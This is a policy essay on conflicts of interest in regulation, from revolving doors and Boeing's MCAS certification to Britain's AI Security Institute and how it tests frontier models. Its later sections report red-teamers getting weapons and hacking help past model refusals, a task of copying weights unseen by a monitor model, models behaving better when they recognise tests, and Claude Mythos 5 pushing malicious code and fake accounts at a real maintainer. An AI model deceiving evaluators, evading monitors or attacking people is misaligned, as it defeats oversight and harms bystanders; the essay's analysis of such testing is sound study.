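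Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model based on their data to estimate the effects of changing the federal rule. Doubling the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because people can avoid the rule by staying below its pay threshold. According to PoliSciData, some congressional staff have avoided a similar rule this way, and those who did were more likely to become lobbyists. A rule based on an official's duties would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

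Existing limits still allow many moves between government and industry. *Revolving Door* (Shaw, 2026) describes an official who ran oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until spring 2026 and by July was lobbying for a natural gas company, which paid $380,000 a quarter. President Trump had chosen not to issue an ethics pledge for his appointees. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, has counted more than 100 former senior Biden administration staff who went to AI companies. Such counts show that moves are common, but they don't show whether anyone did a favour in exchange for a job.

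Longer bans could also put good people off. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states passed such laws. Technical staff differ from legislators, but they may have even better outside offers. Bank regulators already had trouble keeping staff. About 88% of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. Staff with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others.

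Recusal, which keeps an official off particular cases, is more precise. It would directly address the bias that Kubic's team found, without restricting anyone's next job. Officials must already step aside from a company's business while they are negotiating for a job there. Kubic notes in Texas McCombs' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* that the American Accounting Association bars people for five years from reviewing work from a former institution. He thinks the SEC would benefit from a period longer than its current one year. Toynbee, his co-author, warns that this might be hard with so few staff. Recusal is harder when most of an agency's experts came from the same few firms, because fewer qualified reviewers are left to take their cases.

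Divestment requires officials to sell shares that could bias them, as Ian Hogarth agreed to do with some of his AI investments when he led Britain's AI taskforce. It removes an obvious motive for bias, and outsiders can check that it has happened. But the studies described here measured careers, not shareholdings, so they don't show how much divestment helps, and the SEC reviewers were biased without owning any shares. Divesting may cost a recruit a lot of money. Someone leaving a private start-up may hold shares that are hard to sell, or options that are worthless to anyone who leaves early.

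Higher pay is the only one of these remedies that should make recruitment easier. Agencies can pay much less than private employers. A patent examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could earn $160,000. A government can't realistically match the pay of the richest firms, so higher salaries would reduce the temptation to leave without removing it. Jason Chen, Jakub Hajda and Joseph Kalmenovitz also found that paying regulators for performance made them work harder but led more of them to quit, especially the most productive ones, according to ProMarket's profile *Joseph Kalmenovitz*.

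None of this would have reliably stopped the KPMG leak. A ban on contacting the PCAOB would not have kept Sweet from handing over documents he already had, and Wada still worked there. A regulator can protect a secret test with fewer drawbacks by limiting who sees the full list, choosing the sample as late as possible, and drawing a new one whenever someone who knows the old one leaves for a firm it covers. These precautions take some staff time, but they don't make the job less attractive to people the regulator wants to hire.

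## Secondments and checks delegated to the firm

Secondments and delegation both let people do government work without giving up their existing jobs, unlike a move from a firm to its regulator. In a secondment, an outside organisation lends an employee to the government for a fixed period, holds the job open and often keeps paying the salary. Under delegation, a firm's own employees check its products on the regulator's behalf.

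| | Who pays | Who directs the work | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired official | The government | The government | Stays, or looks for another job |
| Secondee | The government, the home employer or both | The government | Usually returns to the home employer |
| Employee with delegated authority | The firm | The firm's managers, under the regulator's rules | Still works for the firm |

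### Why governments borrow staff

A regulator can usually borrow staff faster than it can hire them, and secondees bring current knowledge, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. When a secondee returns to their employer after a year, someone with newer knowledge can replace them.

Secondment also lets a government use staff it could not otherwise afford, if the home employer covers the gap between their usual salary and government pay. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, budgeted $195,200 per technical employee for an expanded federal AI testing centre. That is the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington, and the institute said that senior researchers would need more. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much.

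The main objection to secondments is that a secondee knows who her next employer will be, while the patent examiners who favoured future employers could only guess. The SEC accountants' bias towards former employers also took several years to fade, and a secondee on a one-year loan returns to her firm long before then.

A secondee takes what she has learned back to her firm, such as how the regulator tests products and what it knows about the firm's competitors. Even if she keeps every document confidential, she may be unable to forget which weaknesses the regulator looks for. A regulator that relies on seconded staff may also never train its own specialists.

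How much this matters depends on the work. A secondee who builds software for processing benefit claims has little chance to favour an AI developer, but one who helps decide whether that developer's model is safe has plenty.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before airlines can use it. It has delegated some of this work to manufacturers for more than 50 years. Under the current system, which came fully into force in 2009, a company selects employees to check its designs against the FAA's rules. Boeing had roughly 1,500 of these employees, called authorised representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

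The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to examine new or safety-critical features itself. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows that the FAA departed far from this plan. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 approval tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

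### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design. Its larger engines sat in a different position and made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS could force the plane down.

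The first version of MCAS was less dangerous. It worked only at high speed and when a different instrument measured an unusually high g-force, and it moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test flights had revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. It also dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the faulty reading continued, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

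### How the change escaped review

Boeing had made a full review less likely well before the expansion. An internal email from June 2013 described a plan to avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training by presenting MCAS as part of an existing function. An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to it.

Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted more attention from the FAA. Boeing expected pilots to cope with a malfunction, and federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this to the FAA and had no legal duty to do so.

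When Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016, it sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known.

One authorised representative did raise the right concerns that year, asking about repeated activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. His colleagues either dismissed these concerns or did not investigate them properly. Nobody passed them on to the FAA, and no rule required anyone to.

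On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. It had malfunctioned the day before too, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

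In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the expansion of MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Capture or ignorance?

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed regulatory capture. Their best evidence comes from other disputes, such as those over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

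Ignorance explains more of the MCAS failure itself, since the certification engineers could not object to a change they had not heard about. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's system did not give the representatives enough independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations, but two remain open. One of the two concerns how the FAA assesses new technology in an old aircraft model, which was the difficulty with the MAX.

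The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Boeing's later admission makes that finding seem too generous, but much of what went wrong required no deception. The rules allowed Boeing to withhold its simulator result and its representatives to keep their concerns within the company.

### The safety record

Defenders of delegation can cite decades of safe flying. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported that American airline deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines operated about 90 million flights with one passenger death. Regulators in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best.

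This record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with safe flying, but weaker evidence that manufacturers check new designs well, because it also reflects pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and older aircraft whose faults were found long ago. Manufacturers introduce few new designs in a decade, so millions of safe flights may test the approval process only a handful of times. Regulators grounded two Boeing models approved under the current system, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires and the MAX in 2019. The House report argues that the good record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, though it does not blame delegation for every fault in either plane.

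The FAA could not realistically abolish delegation, because it would need to recruit hundreds of engineers, many of them from Boeing. The stronger criticism is that it delegated the wrong tasks.

### The 2020 law and what Boeing got back

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve any manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees may speak to it directly. The law penalises managers who interfere with them. It also limits how far the FAA can delegate certification of critical new features before checking the assumptions behind them.

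The employees still work for the manufacturer, however. An expert panel that the law set up reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the scope for retaliation, but that managers could still punish a representative through pay or the ranking that decides who loses a job first.

The FAA has since given Boeing back the large task of issuing airworthiness certificates. These confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly when it leaves the factory, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design that every MAX shared. The FAA had taken this task away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Under an arrangement the FAA (2025) announced in September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) said that both had made comparable findings over eight months, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July. It had also raised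 its limit on MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. It had imposed that limit after a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024.

Having FAA and Boeing inspectors work alternate weeks was a sensible test. Like the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, it compared two sets of inspectors doing the same job. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing results, and they may become less careful now that the comparisons have stopped. The FAA could guard against this by taking back a few randomly chosen weeks of inspections each year.

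In design approval, however, the FAA now leaves less to Boeing. It left Boeing too much of the work on flight controls and safety assessments when it first approved the plane. When it approved a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August, the FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work in both areas.

### American schemes for technology staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations. An assignment can last two years and may be extended for two more, and the agency and the lender negotiate who pays. Companies cannot lend staff this way, so AI developers are excluded, but university laboratories they fund are not. The Institute for Progress suggests these loans as a stopgap for the testing centre, but says they would not be enough to staff even a small version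 of it.

The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, works more like fixed-term hiring. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. More than two dozen companies agreed to support it, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. They offer training and consider participants for jobs afterwards, and some of their managers can take leave to join. In June 2026 a presidential order told officials to expand the scheme's recruitment of cybersecurity specialists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

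The government pays these recruits, which removes one source of divided loyalty. They don't automatically have to sell their shares in a technology company, but unless the holding is small or they get a waiver, federal criminal law bars them from working on matters that would affect the shares' value. The same ban covers a company they have arranged to join or return to. It doesn't cover a company they only hope will hire them, which was the patent examiners' situation.

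### Placements in Britain's technology department

openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported in March 2026 that several outside organisations had placed staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy founded by the former prime minister, paid for its adviser Tom Westgarth to work there for 11 months from November 2024. He wrote on his LinkedIn page that he had advised on delivering the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

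Faculty, an AI company, lent the department an employee for four months. During the 2024 election campaign it had also lent someone to Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election. That loan was for one day a week over two months, and Labour valued it at £36,000. This is around £600 an hour, which openDemocracy (2026) treated as a salary but which more likely reflects what Faculty charges its clients. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both came from other departments, so the timing is weak evidence that the loans helped.

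The most confusing case is Laura Gilbert's. She had led the government's AI incubator, a team that builds software for public services. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute had hired her and then lent her straight back to her old job. Gilbert said that the Ellison Institute of Technology had lent her, and that she had returned briefly to hand over her team. After four months she became the Blair institute's head of AI. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* describes her as an Ellison Institute employee on loan to the Blair institute one day a week and to DSIT another. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing services to governments, has funded both institutes.

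openDemocracy called such an arrangement a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues. A handover is a reasonable explanation for a short return, and nothing in the reporting shows that Gilbert favoured anyone. But outsiders can't easily tell who employed her on which day.

The government made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and said the usual ethics rules applied to all secondees. It would not describe the Faculty employee's work. Companies can also pay for staff without lending any. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* that Meta is giving $1 million for AI fellows who will spend a year building open-source tools for public services.

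### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. ARIA doesn't regulate AI companies, but much of the research it funds involves AI. In 2026 Clifford accepted a senior job at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair, so he would have held both positions at once.

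Officials learned of his plans on 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. His new job became public on 2 September.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The next day the Business and Trade Committee asked the government to publish its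 assessment and said nobody had told the committee directly that he was leaving (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September that Clifford would stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. During that time there would be no new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and the department would receive a report every fortnight. The minister had also asked officials to look at stronger procedures for conflicts of interest. He summarised the August terms but did not include the assessment or directly answer the question about the limits of recusal.

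ARIA was already a customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said ARIA's executives had handled the negotiations, and that Clifford had neither taken part in them nor seen them. That may well be true, but recusal suits a conflict that affects a few decisions, and a chair who must step aside whenever AI comes up can't do much of the job.

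### Which safeguard addresses which danger

If the government pays a secondee's salary during the loan, her home employer can't threaten to stop it, although the employer still controls her career when she returns. Paying 1,500 Boeing engineers from the federal budget would be expensive, but the FAA could charge manufacturers a fee and pay the engineers from a common fund, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors.

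A ban on work that affects the home employer addresses favours and misplaced trust. It should usually cover the employer's competitors too, since a secondee from one AI developer could gain from a harsh verdict on another and might learn its secrets. Rivals were useful evaluators in the AES contest, but their attacks were public, unlike a confidential assessment. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a ban this wide would leave a secondee very little testing to do, though she could still train the regulator's permanent staff.

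Published registers address secrecy. A register of secondments could list the organisation lending the staff member, who pays, the dates and the subject of the work. DSIT (2026) published the conditions it set when its head of AI incubation left for the Tony Blair Institute, including a ban on joining commercial discussions that could involve the institute while he remained an official. When openDemocracy asked about Westgarth, the institute replied that he had announced his secondment himself, but the public shouldn't have to rely on secondees to disclose their own secondments. A register doesn't prevent conflicts of interest, so it helps only if journalists or members of Parliament read it and can get answers to their questions.

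A second reviewer from outside the firm guards against honest mistakes as well as bias, and is the only one of these safeguards that might have caught the fault in MCAS. The FAA's certification engineers were supposed to be that reviewer, but they never received the documents that described the change. A reviewer also needs the right to question the firm's engineers directly, including the one who had asked in 2016 what a faulty sensor would do.

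## Britain's AI Security Institute: hiring people who could have built the models

To stop relying on Boeing's engineers, the FAA would have had to hire too many of its own. Testing AI models required few enough people that Britain was able to create a public body to do it, recruiting partly from the companies whose models it would test.

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a taskforce on the most advanced models. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute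 (AISI) in February 2025.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, gave two reasons for the government to test models itself. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside those companies could verify the results. Some national security tests depended on secret knowledge that only governments had.

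The second reason is that a developer probably knows less than the state about what somebody trying to make a biological weapon would still need to find out, so an official with a security clearance may be the better judge of that. This reverses a regulator's usual position, though the developer still knows far more about how its model works.

### Staff, money and pay

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority use of public supercomputers. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much.

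Even so, AISI can't match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and The New York Times reports that many gave up packages worth millions of dollars. Some staff call the job a "tour of duty".

Several of AISI's leaders had held senior posts at AI companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in spring 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Leung became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete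 and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

So AISI has some expertise in building the systems it evaluates as well as in evaluating them, which neither NIST in the 1970s nor AIG's supervisor had. It also has the problems of hiring from industry. SEC accountants were less likely to spot errors in work that their former firms had audited, and an AISI researcher might likewise trust a method because she once used it. When her tour of duty ends, the obvious next employers are the companies whose models she has been testing, which could bias her testing in their favour. I know of no study that has looked for either bias at AISI.

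### Hogarth's shares

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, so his conflict of interest was easier to see and remove. The government published the terms it agreed with him in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

He could not hold investments directly related to AISI's work, and he had four: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with a stake in Faculty that the rules did not require him to sell. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged not to gain personally from them. He must also stay out of purchasing decisions that involve companies he has a financial interest in, and he may not pass confidential information to his outside interests.

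He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, even though the sales came later. He therefore gained nothing from events in between, including any he influenced as chair. This was expensive, because investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion, 225 times as much. A £10,000 stake could have grown to more than £2 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

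The terms leave some gaps. Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He must stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope, but he may keep a small passive interest in them through a shared fund. The larger gap is that the terms cover only the chair, who doesn't run the tests. The people who do are probably tempted more by future jobs than by shares they already own, and making them sell their shares wouldn't remove that temptation.

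### How AISI tests a model

A test starts when a developer agrees to let AISI use a model before release. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces. The testers send the model instructions and see what it does, much as a customer would, but they don't see how the developer uses the model internally.

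Evaluators must next design tasks that bear on a real danger. In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI describes working with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies to identify the most harmful ways someone might use AI in a cyberattack. Its staff work out which skills a model would need and build tasks to test them, from easy to expert level. They had more than 80 automated cyber tests when they wrote the agenda. Another 50 tasks cover the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must copy out a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while doing a legitimate job and without a second model noticing.

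A model may fail such a task because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation means ruling out the second explanation. Testers can let the model write and run code, give it more attempts, or train it further on similar problems. AISI also pairs cyber specialists with AI specialists who work with the model and look for the best it can do, because automated tests "often fail to capture the ceiling".

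Test results also depend on chance. A model that can complete an attack one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. A tester who stops there would report that the model can't complete the attack, but a criminal could keep trying.

Experience of building models probably helps most here, because people who have trained a model know many ways to improve its performance. But the developer's staff know their own model best, so AISI may still miss something they would have tried.

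A score also needs a human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the same task. For misuse, the most useful comparison is between beginners who have the model and beginners who have only the internet. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second completed a step of an attack, the model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. AISI planned studies of this kind and also wanted to check the difficulty of its cyber tasks against human performance. Without that check, a label such as "expert level" depends on the judgment of AISI's specialists.

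How dangerous a model is depends on its safeguards as well as its skill. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets through. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to defeat these safeguards. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI staff ask a chatbot for help with making anthrax. It refused, so they used their own software to send it thousands of prompts until it answered in detail. The team also got hacking advice out of the latest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

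For more ordinary crimes, AISI gives each model many requests, each worded several ways, and has another model grade the answers as substantial, unsubstantial or refusals. This is quick, but it tests only single written requests, and an answer that complies with a criminal request may still be useless.

Finally, AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the problems and reports back. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. A developer can easily verify a gap by repeating the attack, so nobody has to take AISI's competence on trust. The findings also show that the companies' own testing had missed problems.

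### The Mythos evaluation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly, because the model might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A sceptic could have taken this for advertising, since AI companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

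The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The first was a set of exercises in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Each leading model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mythos took over the network in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

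Three successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The conditions also favoured the model, because the network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. But Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with more money might have done better. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

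Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this was little reassurance, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

This is a good example of a credible evaluation. The institute, which had no commercial stake, tested a claim that Anthropic had an interest in exaggerating, confirmed part of it, and published the number of attempts, the token limit and the test's main weaknesses. But most outsiders couldn't repeat the test, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model.

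The test went out of date within weeks. In May a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. Finishing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had done it before. By then AISI had started building harder tests with active defences (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

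### Testing by invitation

AISI has no power to demand a model or delay its release. The government intended this, writing in 2023 that AISI was not a regulator, would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI still took that view in 2026, when it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help the industry develop technical standards.

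Until September 2026, AISI could argue that it didn't need legal power because the leading companies cooperated anyway. Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had released a model without giving it to AISI first. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic, but did not address the fact that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1.

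On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

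The White House reversed its decision after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report of 11 October that developers could share models with AISI again. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI can still no longer take access for granted. They want it to put more effort into other work, such as helping private testing firms meet a common standard. That would make AISI less dependent on early access, but ministers wouldn't learn from such work what the next model can do.

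AISI's access to information about training is also limited. The New York Times reported that companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their best models, whereas AISI says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if the companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. The details matter because a company might have trained a model on problems very similar to those in AISI's tests, in which case a good score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

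The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers days to examine its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster. AISI also uses automated tests before release because they are quick, and its specialists probe models both before and after release. Later testing can correct an earlier mistake, but the public may already be using the model by then.

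AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and agencies. It says the work is too sensitive to publish in full, which is clearly true for biological weapons. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train on them, much as KPMG fixed only the audits it knew inspectors would choose. But outsiders must then trust AISI's verdict where a mistake would be most serious. The government could ask a few independent specialists with security clearance to repeat a sample of the secret tests, as NIST did with the Skipjack cipher, and give them more than five weeks.

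### Volkswagen's diesel cars

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. American car regulators once made a similar assumption when they tested exhaust fumes in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised the test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test.

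In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both passed in the laboratory. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation.

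Volkswagen's cars really were clean in the laboratory, so better laboratory equipment would not have caught the company. Researchers caught it by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, which they could do because anybody can get hold of a car. Regulators were then able to get a confession because they had the power to keep new cars off the market.

AISI has a harder job on both counts. Before a model's release there is no ordinary use to measure, and afterwards the developer holds the records of how people use it. A model can also recognise tests without being programmed to. Its training data may have included descriptions of AI testing, or it may have learned during training to behave well in certain kinds of artificial situation.

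### How often models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the one from the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

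Those models had been asked to look for tests. Later that year, Anthropic reported that about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from one automated safety check included unprompted remarks that it might be a test. The share in which the model detected a possible test could be higher, since a model can do so without any sign of it appearing in the transcript.

Researchers have also measured whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London testing organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and covert actions fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have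 come from the models recognising the tests. Anthropic similarly found that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that it recognised a test made it misbehave somewhat more in some cases.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in the 80% of tests it does recognise. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.2 × 10% = 2% of trials, a fifth of the true rate. These measurements are from 2025, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

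### When a model took real people for a simulation

In July 2026 AISI had the opposite problem with a cyber test. It had given models internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it against people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*). AISI found no real-world harm.

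AISI discovered the problem itself, reported it in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, which allowed it to resume most of its testing (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The restrictions were clearly necessary, but limiting internet access leaves a model with fewer of a real attacker's tools and perhaps makes it more likely to detect that it is being tested.

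AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why Mythos 5 had done it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent behaviour in models from other companies.

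Test recognition can therefore mislead evaluators by making a system behave better or worse. Volkswagen's cars behaved better when they detected a test, whereas Mythos 5 used the idea of a test to justify an attack. The attack still matters even though the model thought its victims were simulated, because it might reach the same wrong conclusion in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

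Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this kind of test because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they recognised the test, they may be no safer than Mythos 5.

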